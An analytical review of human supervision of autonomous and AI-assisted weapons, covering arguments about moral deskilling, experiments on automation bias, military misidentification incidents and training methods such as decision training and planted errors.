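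A mistaken shooting in Afghanistan is harder to classify. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a Ranger platoon in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

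None of Rest's four components clearly failed here. Ramos knew that lives depended on the decision, had reasons for it and took responsibility afterwards. The mistake was about who was where, so better information might have prevented it, but a course in moral reasoning probably wouldn't have. The remaining ethical question is how much certainty to demand before firing when other friendly troops are on the same mountain. Agreement among several observers is weaker evidence if they all share the same mistaken belief.

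Ramos concludes that AI may inform lethal decisions in close ground combat but should not make them. The story gives that conclusion only limited support, because a human leader with elite troops, air support and good communications still made the wrong decision. Ramos accepts that software that flagged contradictions between the sources might have changed the outcome. The story is better evidence for the value of having someone who will answer for a mistake.

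### Kiernan's question

Plans for autonomous weapons often treat human judgement as the fallback if the machine fails. Since people can use only the skills they have learned, Kiernan asks how supervisors could learn the skills for making ethical decisions in battle "if they are never meant to use them operationally".

A person might join a drone unit at 20 and spend six years supervising a system that chooses its targets well. If enemy fighters then mix with a column of refugees and the system prepares to attack, the supervisor can veto the attack. The supervisor may be able to recite the rule on proportionality, but has never had to weigh refugees' lives against the danger from escaping fighters, and so would make this decision as a beginner.

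Kiernan suggests that a drone should alert its operator when a moral choice arises and explain its reasoning. The alerts could help supervisors by picking out the few attacks that need thought from hundreds that don't, but supervisors would get no practice at noticing moral issues themselves. The alerts would also work only if the software could identify moral choices. In the case of Scharre's goatherd, software might correctly classify her as an enemy lookout and send no alert.

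### Vallor's argument

Vallor, a philosopher, sees a danger to the military profession as a whole. Sociologists use the word "deskilling" for what happens when machines make workers' skills redundant, as automated tools did to skilled machinists. Vallor applied the idea to moral skill. Following Aristotle, Vallor regards virtues as habits. People become honest by repeatedly telling the truth, at first with guidance from someone who is already honest, until they can judge whom to tell, when and how much. The argument about weapons has four steps:

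1. Using force ethically takes moral skill, which people acquire only through repeated practice.
2. The practice must come from real occasions, because study and simulation can't replace them.
3. Autonomous weapons take away those occasions, and supervising the weapons is not an adequate substitute.
4. Armed forces that rely on such weapons therefore risk losing the moral skill to use force well, or to supervise machines that use it.

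Vallor illustrates the last step with software that detects an intrusion into a government network and requests a person's approval for a counter-attack. That person is worth consulting only if they have made similar decisions and been corrected by people who already make them well. If software has made these decisions for years, there may be nobody left with that experience.

Vallor argues that if soldiers rarely have time for moral reflection, moral skill becomes more important, because a practised person can see the right action quickly without working it out from principles. Not every officer has this skill, but if nobody in the chain of command has it, a moral catastrophe becomes much more likely.

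Vallor also thinks losing moral skill would matter even if machines used force as well as people do, or better. Many people would regret the loss of craftsmanship even if factories made equally good furniture, and Vallor considers moral skill far more valuable. Ideals of military virtue let a society treat its soldiers as members of a moral community, and can make a lasting peace easier. Vallor's claim is about what is valuable, so no experiment could refute it. Still, it would be hard to justify extra civilian deaths for the sake of soldiers' moral development, and Vallor accepts that any reduction in casualties has to count.

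### The 2026 restatement

Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, defended Vallor's argument in the journal *All Azimuth* in 2026 and added a psychological explanation. It comes from Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 identified three processes that weaken people's restraint in massacres carried out with official approval. Güneysu expects autonomous weapons to encourage all three:

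- **Authorisation:** after a run of successes, operators treat the machine as an authority and its proposals as orders that need no further justification.
- **Routinisation:** killing becomes a series of small technical steps, none of which seems to call for a moral decision.
- **Dehumanisation:** the people under attack become entries in a database.

This is closer to automation bias than to lack of practice, so requiring a written reason for each approval might help more than extra training cases.

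Güneysu's main evidence comes from Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. Güneysu sees early signs of moral deskilling in this and in soldiers' mockery of Palestinian civilians. The reporting describes very poor supervision, but it doesn't show that anyone lost a skill. The army had given sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists, so officers who could judge targets well may not have been told to. Güneysu also blames permissive rules of engagement and a wider normalisation of violence, and says further research must establish how much of the dehumanisation is due to AI.

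Nigel Biggar expects automation to make soldiers "differently skilled" rather than less skilled. Güneysu replies that the different skills may be lesser ones, which is possible but needs evidence. Guha and Galliott call Vallor's prediction of moral deskilling speculative, and Güneysu responds that studies have documented deskilling in civilian occupations such as nursing. But a nurse who loses a technical skill to a machine hasn't necessarily become worse at noticing a patient's distress, so those studies don't establish moral deskilling in armed forces.

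### Practice from ordinary life

Hovd disputes the first two steps of Vallor's argument. Hovd thinks the argument works only if military virtue has little connection to virtue elsewhere. If courage in war is a form of ordinary courage, a decent person already has a great deal of moral practice and mainly has to learn what is going on in an unfamiliar setting. Thompson grew up in a family that valued discipline and integrity and denounced racism in Georgia. He had been a Boy Scout and was active in the Episcopal Church. Hovd thinks this background could have prepared Thompson for My Lai, and that someone like him could supervise autonomous weapons.

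Hovd adds a political argument. If only experience of war enabled people to judge military conduct, civilians could not properly oversee their armed forces.

Vallor's position can withstand much of this criticism. Vallor asks for experience of the same or *similar* decisions, which allows some carry-over. Thompson is only one case, and many of the soldiers who took part in the massacre presumably had families and churches too. Legislators can take months over a decision and call expert witnesses, while a supervisor may have seconds.

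The four components may also carry over to different degrees. Thompson didn't need military expertise to recognise the murder of unarmed villagers as wrong, though he needed great courage to act. A supervisor may face a less clear case, such as a thermal image of three men digging beside a road at night, who could be burying a bomb or repairing a water pipe. A good upbringing would make the supervisor care which it was, but it wouldn't teach them how to tell.

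### How much practice war provides

Another weakness in the second step is that modern soldiers, as Hovd points out, get too few combat experiences to form a habit from them. If moral skill in war came only from combat, hardly any soldiers would ever have had it, and autonomous weapons could not take it away. Soldiers who do have the skill must have built it on something they learned elsewhere.

War can also be a poor way to learn ethical judgement. The legal scholar Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and understands rationally. Real soldiers are often frightened or exhausted, and may never learn whether the person they shot was a fighter. Without that feedback, repetition can establish bad habits as easily as good ones. Combat may even damage the abilities it is supposed to build. *A Taste of Armageddon*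 treats moral injury, the lasting harm that some people suffer from what they do or witness in war, as a deterioration of character. It asks whether armed forces should use autonomous weapons to spare soldiers from it.

The best defense of Vallor's view is that an army needs only enough people who have made these decisions to teach the rest. Suppose one officer in 20 has faced a serious moral decision in combat. A battalion with 40 officers would have two such people on average. If automation reduced the proportion to one in 400, about nine battalions in ten would have none. These figures are invented to illustrate how an already uncommon skill could disappear from most units. This defense works only if experienced officers have learned the right lessons and can teach them.

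### Whether simulation is enough

Vallor doubts that war games and virtual reality have enough "situational richness and moral gravity" to produce genuine virtue. The doubt about richness is weaker for supervisors than for infantry. A simulator can't reproduce the smell and confusion of a street battle, but many supervisors would see a real battle only on a screen, and a good simulation could look exactly the same to them.

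A training exercise can't have the same moral gravity, because the trainee knows that nobody will die. This probably matters least for noticing and judging. An instructor can present 50 ambiguous scenes in a week and explain each one afterwards, which isn't possible in combat. Motivation and character are harder to practise. An exercise can put a trainee under pressure from an angry superior, but refusing a pretend order has few consequences.

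Existing training tools are strongest on the components that are easier to teach. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems (2025)* describes structured activities for people who oversee AI, and reports greater engagement and better moral reasoning among participants in three pilot studies. A company working with the US Military Academy at West Point has built software that lets cadets practise deciding how to use autonomous weapons alongside human teams, according to DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), a US military news story. The software gives each decision an ethical score. The cadets who helped to develop it divided moral agency into understanding, appreciation, choice and reasoning. None of these clearly corresponds to Rest's fourth component, carrying out a decision under pressure.

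### Moral decisions that supervision creates

The third step of Vallor's argument is that supervising decisions is a poor substitute for making them. Vallor expected supervisors to have a fraction of a second to veto a decision, or to watch dozens or hundreds of drones, and possibly to have less freedom than air traffic controllers. Ukraine's experience partly supports this. People who validate targets at the pace of the Avengers platform get plenty of repetition but hardly any practice in moral judgement.

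But supervisors also make decisions that soldiers with rifles don't, such as where a weapon may search. *Conscientious Centaurs*, published by the US Marine Corps University's press, argues that working closely with machines can make people morally vulnerable in new ways, even if the machine makes the lethal decision. A supervisor may feel guilty about a death they neither chose nor prevented.

Hovd thinks the most important new decisions concern scale. Under President Obama, US officials defended individual drone strikes on militant leaders as lawful and proportionate. Judging each strike separately could overlook what it was like for civilians to live beneath armed drones for years. Autonomous weapons could allow far more attacks because they don't each need a pilot. Hovd compares this to a change in the rules of basketball, after which a player with the same abilities may no longer be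 good at the game. Officers could likewise keep their moral character but lack the ideas or information to judge what their institution is now doing. Hovd expects this kind of deskilling mainly among military leaders, so ethics training for console operators alone would not address it.

These decisions weaken Vallor's third step but don't refute it. Setting a search area requires moral judgment, but it may not teach someone to recognise a surrender on a screen. A supervisor who has to intervene during an attack still needs that skill.

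Vallor doesn't regard the loss as inevitable, and says in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014) that technology could also improve moral skills, though market and cultural forces don't currently favour this. Vallor (2013) proposed restricting automated warfare to tasks at which people consistently make intolerable mistakes, and keeping plenty of moral decisions for soldiers elsewhere. An armed force might, for example, automate defence against incoming missiles but have people decide on attacks against vehicles and buildings. Computers could also point out morally important features of a battlefield or give soldiers feedback on their past decisions.

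### Deciding whether to use the system at all

Wood and Rebera place human judgement earlier, in the decision whether to use an opaque system. A system is opaque if people can't see how it gets from its inputs to its outputs, which is true of most AI trained on large datasets. Users may not know what mistakes it could make, so they can't be sure of setting the right limits. Wood and Rebera therefore say that, by default, such systems should not be used. Deveraux also looks for human judgement well before activation, but does not start from a presumption against use.

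Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a limited resource, depleted by fatigue and overload and restored by rest. They argue that a commander should consider an opaque system only if working without it would exhaust the judgement needed for current and upcoming decisions. In their example, an enemy is mobilising but hasn't attacked. The commander can manage for now, but expects to be overwhelmed if a second front opens. If simpler, predictable systems can't help enough and no colleague has capacity to spare, the commander might let an opaque system analyse surveillance data, or let it handle the whole task of finding and shooting down targets, but only incoming missiles and drones.

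The proposal asks several things of training:

- Commanders need enough technical knowledge to foresee a system's likely mistakes and set limits on where and when it operates. Those who lack it shouldn't use the system.
- They need to get to know the particular system, rather as an animal handler learns to read an animal.
- They need the honesty to recognise when their own judgement is failing and the courage to admit it.
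- Senior officers need to know their subordinates well enough to withhold the decision from those who can't make it responsibly.

Wood and Rebera argue that this would also limit deskilling, because people would make most decisions themselves. They imagine a meter that shows how much judgement a person has left, from 100 down to 0. In their view, someone who has delegated tasks to an opaque system should end the day close to 0, and a much higher reading means that person has delegated too much.

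This target seems dangerous because a commander who has used up almost all their judgement by dusk has little left for a surprise attack that night. Nobody can measure how much judgement remains, and exhausted people may be poor judges of their own exhaustion. Ramos had been fighting for twenty hours when he gave the order to fire. A safer rule would be to keep some judgement in reserve and have a rested colleague help decide when to delegate.

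The default of "no" may also have little effect in a long war. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukrainian front-line units operate at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength. Commanders that short of people could truthfully say every day that they would be overwhelmed without the system. Wood and Rebera also concede that they have no sure way to keep a skill from fading if commanders always hand over the related task first, so Kiernan's question remains open for that task.

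The proposal partly answers Kiernan. Supervisors whose weapons act without contact with them still make a serious ethical decision before every launch, which can give them real practice. But they may learn little from it unless somebody investigates what the weapon did and tells them.

### What nobody has tested

Vallor wrote in 2013 that whether a technology causes deskilling is an empirical question that depends on how people use it. There is still very little evidence. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition (2026)* found that conceptual papers and narrative reviews dominate the work on moral deskilling. The one quasi-experiment it describes took place in a classroom. Studies of how other skills fade make moral deskilling plausible, but researchers mostly measured how well people follow procedures and make technical judgements, not whether they notice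 a moral issue or stand by a decision.

Four of the disputed claims could be tested with soldiers:

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral practice in civilian life carries over poorly | Recruits with a strong record of ethical conduct miss as many moral issues in combat scenarios as other recruits | They miss far fewer |
| Real occasions build moral skill | Soldiers improve more after a combat tour than similar soldiers who only trained | They improve no more, or get worse |
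| Simulation is not enough | People who judge well in a simulator often fail to object when an unlawful order takes them by surprise in a live exercise | They object as reliably as experienced officers |
| Supervision does not maintain the skill | Supervisors' scores fall over two years, while those of people who choose targets themselves hold steady | Both groups hold steady |

Researchers would have to test the same people before and after each posting. Armed forces don't assign jobs at random, so any difference found in a single comparison of supervisors with combat veterans could reflect who got which job.

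## Practising for the rare case in which the machine is wrong

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

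The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retells CNN's account of how the error spread. A special operations analyst gave the chatbot classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which recipients treated as ordinary intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

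The story relies on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Three senators have asked for an investigation, but according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, the material they released does not independently establish what happened.

Unnamed officials caught the error, but Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that CNN does not explain how. They may have run a routine check, been well trained or been lucky. Keating considers the analyst's mistake a textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible, but the analyst might also have been unable to interpret the manifest, or been in a hurry. CNN's sources said that the rapid adoption of AI was putting analysts under pressure to produce and share information faster.

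The people who received the report were in a worse position than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because the crew knew a computer had classified the track, while the report looked like a normal document. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. AI makes it easier for them to feel confident while seeing less of the sources. People can practise tracing a claim back to its source, but daily work gives them little reason to do so if the claims are nearly always right.

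### How readily people defer

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how far people would follow a machine whose advice was worthless. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw eight pictures of places, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for 0.65 seconds. One picture reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

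The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs. It then disagreed at random in half the trials.

| | Experiment 1 (laboratory) | Experiment 2 (online) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
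| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

A robot that disagrees at random is wrong whenever the person was right. In the first experiment, it would have been wrong in about 72 per cent of its disagreements, so participants would have done better to ignore it. Making the machine less human barely reduced how often people changed their answers. In the second experiment, they changed their identification in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a humanoid robot and 65.1 per cent with a machine that gave its verdict in a text box.

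The participants were civilians doing a difficult memory task with no feedback. They were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. It is reasonable to take advice from a partner that seems more capable, and they could not find out that this one wasn't. A weapon crew with a second radar to consult might defer much less. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures, and call for studies of people with relevant expertise.

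The experiments cast doubt on whether it helps to make supervisors commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. All the participants did this, and most still deferred to the machine. Committing first would at least record any disagreement. A stricter procedure could also require supervisors to have new evidence before changing their answer.

How much people know about AI seems to affect how they use its advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to using it. Those who knew a little were prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the strongest background. If learning about AI causes this pattern, a one-day introduction could make soldiers more prone to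 automation bias. But the study compared people whose knowledge and experience already differed, and it didn't teach anyone about AI. It also included few experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered its AI knowledge questions correctly.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from the earlier survey.

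In the easier trials, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. These percentages are based on all the easier trials, including those in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after allowing for differences between the groups.

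Cadets were also more responsive than civilians to what they were told about the adviser. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when told it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told testing was still under way. Civilians switched about equally often in both cases. The cadets' behaviour is close to what calibrated trust requires, if the description of the testing is accurate.

It is less clear that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets had chosen a military career and passed a selective admissions process, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians. They were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The civilians did hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice. A difference remained after the statistical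 model adjusted for practice scores, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that they can't prove training caused it.

They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and interpret this as equal aversion to algorithms. These figures are probably misleading. The study counted people as rejecting advice if they kept their first answer, and the number of trials suggests that this included people who already agreed with the AI. About half the advice was right, so without those cases the cadets would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations to reach 44.4 per cent. The civilians' first answers were probably wrong more often, which gave them more reason to switch, so the similar totals don't show that the two groups were equally reluctant.

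People describe themselves as more independent than these experiments suggest. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot could understand morality, and none described following its advice blindly. Perhaps people defer less when answering moral questions than when identifying targets. They may also defer without realising it and explain the decision afterwards with reasons of their own.

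### Why instruction alone is not enough

Governments rely heavily on training to solve this problem. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by October 2024. It urges states to train users to understand what these systems can and cannot do, partly to reduce automation bias. Yet *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, found that automation bias persisted despite training and instructions, and that it affected teams as well as individuals.

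Instruction can still reduce some mistakes. In their 2024 comparison of Patriot and Aegis, Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission in a simulated flight task. A recommendation on the screen can remind someone that they were taught to check it, but nothing prompts that memory when the machine gives no warning.

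In the same experiment, pairs made as many of these errors as individuals. The Army added people to the chain of command for Patriot after 2003, but a second person helps only if that person looks at different evidence or has a separate duty to check.

Trainees also can't learn from instruction how often to check. "The system can be wrong" is true whether it fails once in ten engagements or once in 10,000. A supervisor who checks everything equally carefully will fall behind, and one who has checked 500 correct answers will probably start to check less. Trainees have to practise recognising machine errors and responding to them, and keep practising after the course ends.

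### Letting trainees meet the machine's failures

Trainers can make the machine fail during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008) with 24 participants who ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, a computer aid diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by opening the relevant readings, such as tank levels and flow rates. The researchers measured checking by recording which readings participants opened, rather than by asking them.

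All the participants were warned that the aid might be wrong, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those who had seen it fail went on to check more of the readings, which shows that the experience had an effect beyond that of the warning. They still didn't check everything they needed to. When the aid eventually gave a false diagnosis in the main test, five of the 24 participants followed it. These numbers are too small to show whether seeing failures in training also prevents wrong decisions.

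People seem to judge a machine's reliability from their own experience with it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues also describe research in which drivers who first used a highly capable automated system tended to trust other, possibly less capable ones. Trainers should therefore introduce failures early, before a long run of correct answers sets the trainee's expectations.

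The benefit may not carry over to other kinds of failure. In a related experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, the aid sometimes failed to report a fault. These failures led participants to watch more carefully for missed faults, but not to check the aid's diagnoses more carefully. A supervisor who has learned that a radar can report a missile that isn't there might therefore continue to trust its map.

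A weapons course would need to include failures with different causes. In one exercise, interference could create a false track. Another could use old data, which, according to Keating, probably caused an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 150 people. A third could give trainees a polished intelligence summary that contradicts its attached manifest. Trainees would learn to find and check the evidence behind each kind of output.

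Planting errors in exercises works best where the instructor knows the right answer. An instructor can show that a track was false, but can't similarly prove that a machine overestimated the military value of a bridge. For disputed judgements, trainers could still plant factual errors, for example by supplying an old photograph that shows the bridge without the market that now stands beside it.

Someone with 20 seconds to veto an attack can't check every reading, so trainees would have to practise finding the one most likely to expose a mistake. For a suspected missile, they might check whether a second radar also detects it. Instructors could start without a time limit, then introduce one and shorten it until trainees make the check almost automatically.

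Too many failures in training would teach people to distrust a reliable machine. If it is wrong in one training case out of five but only one real case in 1,000, trainees might stop sound engagements. Instructors can explain that they have exaggerated the error rate, but such explanations alone have a poor record. The experiment also did not show how long people would keep up the extra checking over months of correct answers at work. It may be reasonable for trust to return gradually if the system is reliable, but the supervisor still has to check when something looks unusual.

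### The Vincennes and the Navy's decision training

People can also make a fatal mistake by rejecting correct information from a machine. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas in Iran. The crew had only a few minutes to identify it. Some reported it as a descending F-14 fighter, and the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard.

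Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the system's data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. The crew still had to put those facts together while under fire and expecting an attack. They needed to question their own explanation of what they were seeing, so training them to distrust the computer would not have helped.

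In 1990 the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS, to help crews make decisions in such conditions. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson developed one of its methods, described in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (1998). It has four steps, shown here with an aircraft approaching a ship:

1. **Build a story.** If the aircraft is hostile, where did it come from, why is it flying this way, and what should it do next?
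2. **Test the story.** Which facts don't fit? An attacking fighter would have little reason to climb steadily along a commercial air route.
3. **Evaluate it.** What would have to be true to explain those facts away? If the officer needs one assumption after another, the story is probably wrong.
4. **Plan for being wrong.** What would the ship do if the aircraft turned out to be an airliner, and what information could still change the decision?

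Instructors used an imaginary crystal ball to keep an officer from stopping at the first explanation. They told the officer that the crystal ball showed this explanation was false, and asked what else could account for the evidence. When the officer found another explanation, they ruled that out too. A supervisor could practise the same way on a machine's answer, by supposing that the label "missile" is wrong and explaining how the screen could still look as it does.

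The method includes a quick check of whether to stop and think. Officers go through the steps only if there is time, a mistake would have serious consequences, and something about the situation is unfamiliar or doubtful. In tests with naval officers, those with a few hours of this training noticed more conflicting evidence and considered more alternative explanations. This is encouraging, but the officers were working through simulated scenarios soon after the lessons.

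Other TADMUS researchers trained people to perform under stress. Trainees learn what stress does to them, practise ways of coping, and then do the task while the instructor gradually adds noise, time pressure or extra work. Saunders, Driskell and colleagues pooled 37 studies of this approach, with 1,837 participants, in *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (1996). The training reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress, although few of the studies involved conditions like those on a warship. In *Does Stress Training Generalize to Novel Settings?* (2001), Driskell, Johnston and Salas found that the benefits carried over to a new source of stress and a new task. This matters for rare events because people can't rehearse the exact emergency they will face.

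In *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), Entin and Serfaty taught whole naval teams to recognise signs of overload and to pass on information before anyone had to ask. In one version, the leader also gave regular, brief summaries of the situation. The trained teams performed better than a control group. Such summaries could help a supervisor's colleagues notice that the supervisor has misunderstood something, but this is useful only if they feel able to say so.

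None of these studies followed crews for years. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, mistook American jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman for anti-ship missiles. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the cruiser fired at two of them within about a minute, hitting the first and narrowly missing the second. A legal officer in the strike group noticed that the supposed missile was now marked with the blue symbol for a friendly aircraft. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the battle watch captain gave no order to stop or hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

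According to The Washington Times (2025), Navy investigators concluded that the Gettysburg's captain had low situational awareness and that the team around him could not help him regain it. The case suggests that the lessons of one shootdown will not protect a navy for decades unless each new crew learns and practises them. It is not a test of TADMUS, because the published accounts don't establish what decision training the crew had received.

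The four-step method is the most useful remedy where the truth is disputed, because an instructor can judge whether someone considered the contrary evidence without having a single correct answer. Two officers might disagree about an attack and both reason well. With only seconds available, the quick test would usually lead them to act on what they already believe, so training has to give them enough experience of different situations beforehand to recognise that something is wrong.

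### Scenarios that trainees cannot predict

Pilots practise emergencies in simulators, but they often know which emergency is coming. *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies such as a stall. The pilots responded well when the emergencies were presented as they usually are in training, but more slowly and much less consistently when the same events came unexpectedly. They knew the procedures, but training had taught them less about recognising when to use them.

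In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues tested whether unpredictable training better prepares pilots for surprises. Twenty pilots practised dealing with faults that made an aircraft hard to control. One group knew what to expect, while the other met varied problems without knowing what would come next. When both groups then faced an unexpected new problem, the second group handled it better.

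If a scenario is announced beforehand, pilots know the fault before it begins and practise only the response. In an unpredictable scenario, they also have to notice that their current explanation no longer fits what they see and find a better one. A weapon supervisor must do the same when a supposed missile begins to behave like an aircraft.

The study had ten pilots in each group and tested them in the same simulator, so it can't show how large the benefit would be in a real aircraft or how long it would last. The pilots had to react quickly, which makes the study more relevant to a short veto period than studies in which people had time to deliberate. When the moral judgement is disputed, surprise could help people practise noticing that the situation has changed, but they would still need discussion to learn how to judge it.

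Stensrud, Simonsen and colleagues (2024), in *Situation Awareness Training as a Prerequisite for Handling Complexity in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, propose something similar for soldiers who operate groups of surveillance drones. They vary how many things the operator must keep track of and how fast these change. More civilians near a military target, for example, would make the situation more complex. Training has three phases:

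1. Operators learn which tasks the drones can do alone in simple, complex, slow and fast-changing situations.
2. They see how the drones' need for help changes as one kind of situation turns into another.
3. They plan and carry out simulated missions, choosing when to leave the drones alone, when to share a task and when to work closely with them. They receive feedback on each choice and can learn from choosing wrongly.

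The third phase includes situations that become simple again, so that operators practise returning control as well as taking it. Stensrud and colleagues expect the planning to help operators anticipate trouble before they are too busy to think. They report no results, but their proposal improves on merely surprising operators because it has them practise predicting what the machine will soon be unable to do.

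A course for weapon supervisors should also include exercises in which nothing goes wrong. If every session contains a false track, trainees will search for it and think they are alert. An instructor could run four uneventful sessions and put two different errors in the fifth. This would use a lot of expensive simulator time, but it would resemble the job more closely. Instructors would also have to keep writing new scenarios, since trainees learn to recognise old ones, as Patriot crews did.

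### Why people miss rare targets

Even skilled people who are paying attention become worse at finding something when it hardly ever appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Their participants looked for tools on screens cluttered with other objects. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the screens contained one, and 30 per cent when only one screen in 100 did.

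People who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they say one is there, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. Their eyesight and knowledge of the target haven't deteriorated, so another lesson on what it looks like may not help much.

Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), slipped breast X-rays with known results into a hospital's ordinary screening work, where cancer was rare. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half the X-rays showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

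In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues used simulated X-ray images of luggage to test ways of reducing these errors. The most promising method was a short burst of practice in which weapons appeared often and people learned after each bag whether they had been right. When weapons became rare again and the feedback stopped, people still detected more of them than without the practice.

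Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues then tried this with 125 newly trained American airport screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013). The screeners examined three sets of bags in which at most 5 per cent contained a threat, then a set with feedback in which half did, and finally another set with few threats. They found a larger share of the threats in the last set than in the first three. The benefit carried over from frequent threats to rare ones, but the researchers measured it only immediately afterwards, so it might fade before the end of a shift.

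### Planted threats

Airports also increase the number of apparent threats that screeners see during ordinary work. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. It displays a message when the screener reports the threat, explaining that it was artificial, or when the screener misses it. Screeners thus get practice and immediate feedback on the job, and know that the next bag could contain a threat. Airports can also use the images to measure screeners' performance.

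Koller, Hardmeier and colleagues found in *Investigating training, transfer and viewpoint effects* (2008) that regular computer-based practice with X-ray images helped screeners detect both the threats they had trained on and new ones that looked similar. The benefit may not extend to threats that look quite different. There is also little direct evidence that planted images help screeners catch real bombs, because real bombs are too rare for a study to measure the effect.

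A planted event for a weapon supervisor would be an error by the machine, such as a civilian lorry labelled as a missile launcher. Without planted errors, the supervisor would see hundreds of correct labels for each wrong one. That rarity is likely to make the wrong ones easier to miss, as it did in studies of people who searched images themselves. Someone checking a machine's answer may also be affected by automation bias, the tendency to trust the machine too readily. Planted errors would address both problems by making wrong answers more common and showing supervisors the ones they had accepted.

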